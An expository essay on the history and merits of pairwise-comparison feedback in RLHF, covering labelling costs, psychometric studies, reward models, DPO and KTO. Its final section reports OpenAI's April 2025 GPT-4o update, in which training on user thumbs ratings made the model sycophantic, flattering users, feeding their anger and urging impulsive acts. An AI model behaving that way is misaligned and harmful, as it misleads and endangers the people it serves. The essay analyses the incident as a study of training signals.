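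The researchers decided that future projects should work in batches, collecting labels, then training the reward model, then training the language model, before collecting more labels. They chose batches because they made the software simpler and the labellers easier to check, not because of price, and they gave up a method that had done better on summaries. The decision therefore fits the explanation based on tools better than the one based on data cost.

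### Paying for better labels

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to get better labels. They collected comparisons in batches, returned to showing labellers two summaries at a time, and recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. They paid labellers by the hour rather than by the comparison, which presumably made them less likely to rush. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. Before reading the original post, labellers had to write down what they understood each summary to mean.

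On a test set where guessing would give 50% agreement, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The data was no longer cheap. The project collected 64,832 comparisons, and labellers spent thousands of hours on the training set. If that means only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, compared with a few seconds in 2017. Even at the minimum wage used in the 2017 estimate, those hours would cost $14,500, or about 22 cents per comparison, not counting the researchers' own time.

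The researchers still economised by usually buying one label per comparison, which let them cover more comparisons. Taking the majority view of three labellers would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Labellers also marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred.

The results strongly supported RLHF. Labellers preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. For a model about ten times the size, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models' longer summaries. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and imitation.

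But this test set bought comparisons against free demonstrations. The imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts, often carelessly. In a fair test, labellers would have spent as much time writing good summaries as they spent on comparisons, and a model would have been trained on those summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say they did not run this test because it would have been "prohibitively expensive". Because of cost, then, one of the main results in favour of comparisons did not include the most relevant competitor, though this does not show that comparisons were worse than demonstrations.

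### InstructGPT buys rankings

OpenAI then applied the method to many kinds of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which was built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI passed a screening test and did the labelling. The data came from several sources and included about 13,000 demonstrations, more than Lambert's figure of 10,000.

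| Training step | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | Human work on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write an answer |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Most prompts for the last two steps came from customers, who had typed them into a test page for earlier versions of the model. A notice on the page said that OpenAI might use the prompts for training. OpenAI got these prompts as a byproduct of running its service, but it still had to pay for the judgements.

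To collect comparisons faster, contractors ranked four to nine answers at once. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Judging those 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 answers instead of nine. Across all training prompts, the rankings produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

The extra pairs were less useful than independent ones because each answer appeared in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, memorising its training data and doing worse on new cases. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also reduced computation because they had to run the reward model only once per answer.

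Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor, "for cost reasons", though they acknowledge that a second label would have shown where people disagree. This is as plain a statement about cost as any in these papers, but it explains only the number of labels, not their format.

The researchers say that the data and computing for InstructGPT together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Contractors preferred that model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

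OpenAI rejected a cheaper source of training data because it worked less well, which counts against the idea that developers choose the cheapest data. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two free public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN model 78% of the time and to those of the T0 model 79% of the time. Their explanation is that public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas.

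InstructGPT also beat a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations, winning about 73% of the time. But again, the researchers did not test how much that model would have improved if they had spent the comparison money on more demonstrations.

OpenAI's researchers knew they could buy other kinds of feedback. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe a summary's faults or correct them, and Stiennon and colleagues suggested edits and explanations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons were "not necessarily the most efficient way" to give a signal, and proposed edits and written critiques. These costs were so small beside GPT-3's that OpenAI could probably have afforded a serious trial of edits or critiques. Its three language projects still trained their reward models on choices or rankings, so by then habit and working software may have mattered as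 well as price.

### Anthropic drops the demonstrations

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar assistant from Anthropic, which several former OpenAI researchers had helped to found. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the better reply. Others tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, so that the conversation would explore bad behaviour thoroughly.

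When comparisons are collected inside a conversation, one person supplies both the prompt and the judgement. Anthropic also returned to something like the continuous labelling that OpenAI had abandoned, but at a slower pace. It updated the models about once a week and gave the new versions to the crowdworkers, who judged them to be much better.

Anthropic's largest change was to leave out demonstrations, the training step that needed writers. InstructGPT had first been trained on written answers. Anthropic instead gave its model a long prompt containing sample conversations, trained it to behave as if that prompt were always present, and then trained it on comparisons. Bai and colleagues called this procedure somewhat simpler than OpenAI's.

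To test what writers might have added, Bai and colleagues hired professionals to write both sides of some conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies over the writers' replies about 57% of the time. If that held more widely, a model trained to imitate such writers could not have become as good as the existing one. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, since it may not reflect real tasks.

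Comparisons were not yet universal. Google's LaMDA, another conversational model from 2022, learned from absolute ratings of single replies and did not use reinforcement learning. Even a well-funded team like Google's could still choose a different format for the same problem.

Later teams had less reason to collect other kinds of feedback. Ziegler and colleagues had released code and some of their labels, Stiennon and colleagues all of their summary comparisons, and Bai and colleagues their helpfulness data. A university group in 2022 could therefore get comparisons for free, but would have had to pay a good deal for a large set of ratings or critiques. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's first major attempt to replace human judgements of harm with AI-written ones, still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

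### Saving bought labels with public votes

An earlier Anthropic project had looked for a way to buy fewer comparisons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) noted that good human feedback "may be expensive" and that a small dataset could limit the reward model, which they call a preference model. The internet has many judgements that people have made for other reasons.

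They added a stage of training between ordinary pretraining and the bought comparisons. In this stage the model learned to tell better texts from worse ones using three public sources:

- On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, users vote on answers, so a popular answer can count as better than an unpopular one.
- Votes on Reddit serve the same purpose.
- On Wikipedia, editors quickly undo vandalism, so the page without the vandalism can count as better than the page with it.

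The model then trained on a smaller set of judgements about the task in question. The researchers tested this approach on tasks such as choosing the better of two summaries, with either 500 or 5,000 pairs for the final stage. The extra stage of training on public votes made large models noticeably more accurate in both cases. A model could learn much of what people generally prefer from these votes, though not exactly what Anthropic wanted, so it had less to learn from the paid labels.

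The same project produced some of the best early evidence on whether comparisons work better than imitation. Askell and colleagues compared learning to rank texts with learning to imitate the good ones. Ranking was clearly more accurate when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, and its lead tended to grow with model size. It had little or no advantage when there were only two possible verdicts, such as whether code passed its tests. Comparisons therefore seem to have a benefit beyond price for the open-ended requests that make up most of an assistant's work.

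### Did RLHF descend from recommender systems?

Recommender systems had trained on pairs for years before 2017, with the same loss that reward models use. The citations are only weak evidence that RLHF inherited the idea from them.

Christiano and colleagues trace their formula to Bradley and Terry's statistical work, to work by psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard on how people choose, and to the Elo system for rating chess players. The gap between two clips' rewards predicts which clip a person will prefer, just as the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. They credit earlier work on reinforcement learning for the idea of training a system on people's choices. They say their way of asking for comparisons closely follows Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), and their overall approach is the same as in two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues. They do not cite Joachims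 or Rendle.

| Work | Main sources named for learning from comparisons | Cites Joachims? | Cites Rendle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Statistics, psychology, chess ratings, earlier reinforcement learning | No | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues | The 2017 paper | No | No |
| Stiennon and colleagues | The 2019 paper, research on learning to rank | Yes | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | The 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers | No | No |

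Stiennon and colleagues are an important exception. They write that their approach to reward modelling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank", and they cite a textbook, two early papers that used explicit judgements, and two papers by Joachims on clicks, including the one from 2002. Paul Christiano, who led the team, also co-wrote the 2017 paper, so at least one of its authors had put his name to this account by 2020.

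That sentence may be a belated acknowledgement of where the idea came from, or the researchers may have noticed afterwards that another field had the idea first. The second seems more likely, because the 2017 paper is quite specific about its sources and search is not among them. But researchers don't cite everything that influenced them, and one could easily have learned about pairwise losses from a course or a colleague.

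Historians of the method also make little of the connection with recommender systems. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace RLHF back through control theory and reinforcement learning to theories of utility, starting with a French book on logic from 1662. They mention recommender systems only as another technology that raises the question of whether to follow what people say they want or what their behaviour implies. They also observe that RLHF papers seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related field that infers rewards from behaviour, and attribute this to the engineering path that led to a reliable version of RLHF. That omission is a reason not to treat missing citations as proof that recommender systems had no influence.

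Some people worked on both reward learning and recommender systems. Milli, who led the 2023 study of Twitter's algorithm, had earlier written a paper on reward learning with Hong Jun Jeon and Anca Dragan, which Stiennon and colleagues cite. If she carried ideas between the fields, then, she took them from reward learning to recommender systems. Stiennon and colleagues also cite the 2016 description of YouTube's recommender as an example of how optimising a simple measure can lead a system to promote clickbait.

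Ziegler and colleagues modeled a choice among four texts with a formula of the same form as the one YouTube used for a choice among millions of videos. This is weak evidence that one field borrowed from the other, because the formula is a standard way to turn scores into choices.

The fields also adopted pairwise comparisons for different reasons. Joachims had to use them because clicks supported no other kind of judgement. RLHF researchers could ask people any question. They tried ratings in 2019 but gave them up, mainly because the paid labelers' work was too hard to check.

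## Whether comparisons won on merit

Comparisons may have become standard because they worked better than the alternatives. Three arguments support this view: people are more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them, judging an answer is easier than writing one, and safety researchers wanted a method they could later extend to work that people cannot easily judge. Only the first is a reason to prefer comparisons to ratings, since the other two favour any kind of judgement, including ratings, over demonstrations.

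### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

The theory behind the consistency argument dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement. He assumed that each item has a fixed quality s, but that a person's impression of it varies from moment to moment. Someone comparing two items picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest version of the law, the two impressions vary independently and follow normal distributions with the same spread σ, so

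P(a preferred to b) = Φ((s_a − s_b) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the qualities differ by 1 and σ is also 1, a person picks the better item 76% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model makes similar predictions with a slightly different curve. In both, only the difference in quality matters, so a strict teacher and a generous one can prefer the same essay even if they would give it different marks.

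### Comparing against scoring

*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people are more consistent when they compare items than when they grade them. Six Microsoft employees with experience of judging search results assessed web pages for 51 queries. For some queries, they graded each page on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect. For others, they saw two pages and chose the more relevant one, with no option to call a tie. Assessors who compared the same pages agreed on about 76% of choices. When the researchers inferred the choices from the grades, agreement was about 66%.

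The size of that gap depends on pages with equal grades, because the researchers broke those ties at random. They calculated that comparing would still do better if assessors had agreed on up to about 70% of the tied pairs, and that grading would do better above 80%. Tied pages are presumably the hardest to choose between, so agreement above 80% seems unlikely.

Comparing was also faster per judgement, with a median of 2.9 seconds against 6.3 for grading. But grading a list of 15 pages takes 15 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 105. Carterette and colleagues cut the number of comparisons to about 40 by setting aside bad pages and inferring some choices from others (someone who prefers A to B and B to C almost always prefers A to C). At the median speeds, 40 comparisons take about 115 seconds and 15 grades take about 95, so comparing still took longer for the whole list.

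The assessors also tried a version that let them say they "definitely" preferred a page. When one assessor used that option, another made the same definite choice only 13% to 25% of the time. If ratings of preference strength are generally this noisy, Anthropic lost little information when it reduced its eight-point ratings to wins and losses.

The pattern extends beyond web search. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They converted the numbers into comparisons before counting errors, so that both kinds of answer were judged the same way.

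| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
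| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Judging relevance of image results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(Taglines and image relevance have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.)

Comparing items was faster and more accurate than judging them one at a time in all seven tasks. Some of the time saved presumably came from giving one answer per pair instead of two. The gain in accuracy was smallest for judging taglines, which is probably the task closest to judging a chatbot's writing.

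Comparisons can have a lower error rate than scores and still be the worse method, because a score contains more detail than a choice. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated how accurately each method recovers the true qualities of d items from n judgements. For scores, the expected squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. For comparisons, it is d/n times the variance of their noise, times a factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Both errors are proportional to d/n, so the better method depends on how noisy each is, not on the number of items or judgements. The researchers could only bound the factor for comparisons within a wide range, so they advise measuring the noise in a small trial before choosing.

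They also tested this on their own data, using five workers per method. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates of distances and pitches, but scores were very slightly better for spelling mistakes, where the two methods had been about equally noisy. When the aim was only to order the items correctly, comparisons did better on all three tasks.

### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

With language models, ratings and pairwise comparisons can produce different winners. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate answers from 1 to 7 and separately compare the same answers in pairs. They report that the methods disagreed on about 60% of 500 pairs, but in most of these cases one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods gave different winners in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

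Some of this is ordinary disagreement between annotators. Even on comparisons alone, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others only about 63% of the time. But the results also show that which answer annotators consider better depends partly on how they are asked.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings from the AI model GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a request, and people judged its picks against answers from a fixed rival model. The table shows how many percentage points higher each reward model's win rate was than the win rate of randomly picked answers.

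| How people judged the result | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing answers | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating answers | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each reward model did better on its own kind of test, which supports the earlier concern that tests like Arena favour training on comparisons. The result still somewhat favours comparisons, because the reward model trained on them scored six points higher on its own kind of test and less than one point lower on the other.

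Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published studies also favour comparisons, and they found only one that argues the opposite. One reason is that ratings cannot separate two answers that both get the top score, and people in the Bansal study gave a large share of answers a perfect 7. As chatbots improve, more of their answers reach the top of the scale, so this advantage of comparisons has probably grown.

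Developers may still have reason to collect both ratings and comparisons. Fageot and colleagues found in simulations that a mixture could beat either method alone for the same budget when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) argues similarly that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons are far better at ordering the leading candidates once those have been identified.

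### Other kinds of feedback

The 2017 test with simulated judges showed no general advantage for comparisons on Atari games. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on ten simulated tasks, such as walking and driving. A program that knew the true reward supplied six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. The two kinds based on descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. Across the tasks, other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Adding errors to the feedback worsened results more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions.

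No people took part, so this experiment cannot test whether people compare more reliably than they score. It also gave each method about 10,000 pieces of feedback, although 10,000 corrections would take a person far longer than 10,000 comparisons. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice. Their results suggest that learning algorithms do not particularly need comparisons, so any special merit comparisons have must come from the people making them.

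The experiments with people are small. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that ratings from eight people trained a simulated robot nearly as well as a program's ratings did, even though the participants often rated similar performances differently. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users compared behaviours either in pairs or in groups, through an interactive display. For the same time spent giving feedback, the group display produced the better system in seven of ten sessions. Ten sessions are too few to settle which method is better, but the result suggests that pairs may not be the best form of comparison.

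### Why judging can beat doing

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, such as the backflip in the 2017 project, so a model trained on their judgements can perform better than one trained to imitate them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, connect this to what they call the generation-verification gap, meaning that checking a solution is often simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a judge only needs to learn that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than the others, while a learner walking through the maze needs to know the right direction at every point.

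Swamy and colleagues investigated why training a language model with a reward model works better in practice than training it directly on the same comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method introduced in 2023, trains directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The difference is puzzling because a reward model contains no information beyond the comparisons it was trained on, and Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same language model. But when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts both ways, using the same comparisons and the same training algorithm, using a reward model did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all the data or a fraction of it.

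The researchers' preferred explanation for the gap is that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the ways of writing that satisfy that rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the summarising model picked out good summaries about as well as one that matched it in size. The researchers also considered five other explanations, including that reward models benefit from more varied data, and judged that none accounted for the whole gap.

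If they are right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. They tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** There is little to plan in two words, so writing them is about as simple as judging them. The reward model's advantage fell to about one percentage point at most.
- **Matching a reference.** The researchers replaced the usual judgements with ROUGE-L, a formula that scores a summary by its overlap with one a person has written. A judge would need to know the person's summary of every post, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it out. The advantage vanished.

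This is good evidence that the gap matters for summaries, although the main tests used an AI model, GPT-4o, as the judge. But both routes used comparisons, so the experiment supports reward models rather than comparisons in particular. A reward model can also learn from ratings, and Swamy and colleagues cite research in which learning a reward model from demonstrations worked better than imitating the demonstrations.

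The argument also assumes that people judge well. In OpenAI's 2019 project, labellers rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences, apparently because copying was easy to check. Judging the summaries was easier than writing them, but the labellers don't seem to have judged how good they were.

### A first step towards supervising stronger systems

Some of the people who developed RLHF had a longer-term reason for wanting models to learn from judgements. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He considered training on people's evaluations, perhaps made with help from other AI systems, the simplest plausible approach to alignment. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because the consequences of an action can be hard to evaluate, but he thought researchers would struggle to make progress on that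 problem until the basic method worked.

Jan Leike and colleagues set out a similar plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For harder tasks, they proposed training AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.

Christiano's essay also answers critics within the AI safety community. Some argued that RLHF hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI more profitable, and others that it hid problems without solving them. Christiano replied that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially, partly because imitation worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later anyway. If imitation did work nearly as well, RLHF's early results were not the main reason to develop it, which counts against the view that it won on merit.

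Another criticism concerns whose judgements count. Leike's team claimed that its approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supply enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues respond that whoever builds a product with RLHF still has to decide whose preferences to include and how to weigh them.

Christiano wrote his essay after RLHF had become controversial, so he may have remembered his reasons as tidier than they were. But the 2017 paper already listed the goal of teaching systems behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, so the safety motive is probably genuine, and it is separate from both price and short-term results. It explains why these researchers wanted human judgements, but not why they collected them in pairs, since ratings, corrections and written criticism would have served the same purpose.

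### What a single score assumes

Even if comparisons are more reliable than ratings, developers still convert them into one score per answer, and that step can lose or distort information. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) examines what comparisons leave out. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while model B slightly improves the style of two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A's improvement matters far more. The paper proves that no training method using only such choices can always find the best model, because the same choices are consistent with different views of what matters.

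The Bradley-Terry model does infer the size of a difference, but only from how reliably people choose one answer over the other. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake and nearly everyone would prefer one without the medical error, so the formula would treat the two corrections as about equally important. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer. If w is that amount, the reward model learns by minimising

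Σ (r_better − r_worse − w)²

They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements and report that adding them to training improved results on Arena-Hard, a test of chat models. The payments were hypothetical, and the proof doesn't show how often ordinary comparisons lead to a bad choice in practice. But the labellers said that naming an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing an answer, so labelling time is a poor explanation for why developers rarely ask how much better an answer is. Habit or doubts about the quality of such labels seem more likely explanations.

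A second assumption is that the same scores can predict every match. Scores that capture how often people prefer A to B and B to C also determine how often they should prefer A to C. This follows from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, which states that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.

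The Bradley-Terry model underestimated how often the stronger of two closely related language models would win. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes that were not ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For versions of one model, the log-odds of the stronger version winning were 1.37 times the prediction, which turns a predicted 70% chance of winning into 76%. The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

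Thurstone's law can explain this. Its general form allows the impressions of two items to rise and fall together, with correlation ρ:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((s_a − s_b) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

Similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the choice between them depends on the few details that differ. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.47.

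The error is minor for a leaderboard, because correcting it barely changes the order. It could matter more for reward models, which are often trained on pairs of answers from the same model. If the effect exists there too, a reward model's scores could exaggerate small differences between similar answers. Bakshi and colleagues leave this as a hypothesis, since they studied scores for whole models, not individual answers.

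The most basic assumption is that people have a preference to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't, citing decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no stable opinion on. It reports that one person in one dataset rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17% of cases.

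These inconsistencies did not average out. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistent annotators were not just careless, because the inconsistencies also appeared among people who passed attention checks. Whether removing the least consistent annotators' labels would produce better reward models remains untested.

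Both datasets contain ratings, so this evidence could even count in favour of comparisons. The paper acknowledges that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier, and that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But a forced choice can also hide the lack of a preference, because the person still has to pick a winner. When Bansal's annotators could call a tie, they did so for 31% of pairs.

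Lambert and colleagues trace these difficulties to the fields from which RLHF borrowed. Control engineers minimized quantities such as the energy a machine uses, for which a best solution exists. The idea of reward came from the study of animal learning. Reinforcement learning combined these ideas, and its methods rely on a stable reward, meaning that the same action in the same situation always earns the same amount. Human preferences change over time, and some economists doubt that anyone can measure them, partly because people also have preferences about their own preferences. This history suggests that developers adopted a single score partly because their algorithms required one. But the criticism applies equally to reward models trained on ratings, so it gives no reason to prefer ratings to comparisons.

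### When low cost is a merit

Data cost and merit are hard to separate because cheaper labels produce better models. The formula from Shah and colleagues makes this concrete. With n scores, the expected error is dσ²/n. If each score takes t hours and a team can pay for H hours, then n is H/t and the error becomes

dσ²t / H

On a fixed budget, halving the time per label doubles the number of labels, which reduces the error as much as halving the variance of the noise. A team that chooses comparisons because they give the best model for its budget is responding to both cost and merit, and may not know which mattered more.

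Experiments could still show whether comparisons won because they are more informative or because they are cheaper. Comparisons are more informative if they win when every method gets the same number of labels. If they win only when every method gets the same budget, their advantage is price. A convincing experiment would test comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and written criticism under both conditions. It would also evaluate the resulting models in more than one way, since each method tends to do best on its own kind of evaluation.

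Developers' choices after prices change can also help show whether comparisons won on merit. When Bansal's team bought labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, 24,600 ratings cost $150 and 46,500 comparisons cost $600. Each comparison cost about twice as much as a rating because the team had the model judge every pair in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the answer shown first. If a developer still chooses comparisons at such prices, the reason is not a lower price per label, which leaves merit and habit as the likelier explanations. An equal-budget test could help tell those two apart.

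## Thumbs, chat logs and public votes from users

A popular chatbot, unlike the systems in the early RLHF projects, gets feedback from ordinary use, when people click thumbs up or down, complain in their next message or leave. This feedback is nearly free but has not replaced paid comparisons, which suggests that low cost alone did not decide which methods became standard. Several companies have tried training on it, and it has worked much better for some products than for others.

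### Why thumbs do not fit a pairwise loss

The loss used for reward models, −log σ(r_a − r_b), needs the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most feedback in practice is unpaired in this way.

Pairing a liked answer from one conversation with a disliked answer from another doesn't help much. If one user likes an answer about boiling eggs and another dislikes an answer about a tax dispute, the ratings may differ because the tax question was harder. The Bradley-Terry model also uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so it gives no common scale for different prompts.

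Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same limitation. In place of a reward model's score, it uses the change that training has made to an answer's probability:

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is that probability before this stage of training. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(r_better − r_worse)), where the constant β affects how far the model moves from its starting point. Computing this loss still requires both a better answer and a worse one.

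Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) keeps r but compares it with a reference point z instead of a second answer:

- for a good answer, v = λ_D σ(β(r − z))
- for a bad answer, v = λ_U σ(β(z − r))
- loss = the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones

The loss falls when a good answer becomes more likely, or a bad one less likely, relative to the reference point. The reference point measures how far the model as a whole has moved from where it started. If the model raises the probability of good answers in a crude way that also changes everything else, the reference point rises too and the loss barely improves. Computing the reference point exactly would be slow, so training estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the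 same batch.

Suppose z is 0.5 and training has made an answer about 12 times as likely as before, so r is 2.5. With β at 0.5 and both weights at 1, the loss is 0.27 if the user liked the answer and 0.73 if they disliked it.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They found that losses typically weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains, a pattern called loss aversion. KTO can imitate this by making λ_U larger than λ_D, but its default weights are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did better on most tests when good answers counted at least as much as bad ones overall, so the method draws more on the reference point than on loss aversion.

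DPO changes the model most on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, while KTO barely changes it on answers whose r is very far from z. This makes KTO less sensitive to misclicks, but it can also keep the model from learning from feedback that is correct but difficult to learn.

### What KTO's results show

Ethayarajh and colleagues argued for KTO explicitly on the basis of data supply. They described comparisons as relatively scarce and expensive, and good-or-bad judgements as "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect in the real world". They expected the model to learn less from each judgement, but hoped that having more judgements would make up for it.

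KTO did better than its developers expected. They split existing comparisons into single answers, marking each winner good and each loser bad, and KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. In another experiment, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the training data. GPT-4 rated the KTO model's answers above reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO, although the margin of error was about four points.

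These experiments show that a model can learn from single judgements, but not that it can learn from users' thumbs ratings. Annotators had judged both answers in most of the original pairs, whereas thumbs ratings come only from users who chose to click. The researchers split comparisons into single judgements because the standard academic datasets were already in comparison format. They attribute this to the success of methods that needed comparisons. This is path dependence, since even people trying to replace the established format relied on it for their data.

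### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, soon provided a public test of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

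OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, safe or consistent with the company's written principles, and others measure whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the sycophancy worse.

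Adding a thumbs reward can change which answer training favors, even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on the thumbs reward. If the primary reward makes up 80% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.14 higher overall. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. OpenAI did not give the real weights.

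Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour found no serious problem, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group who tried the new model with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

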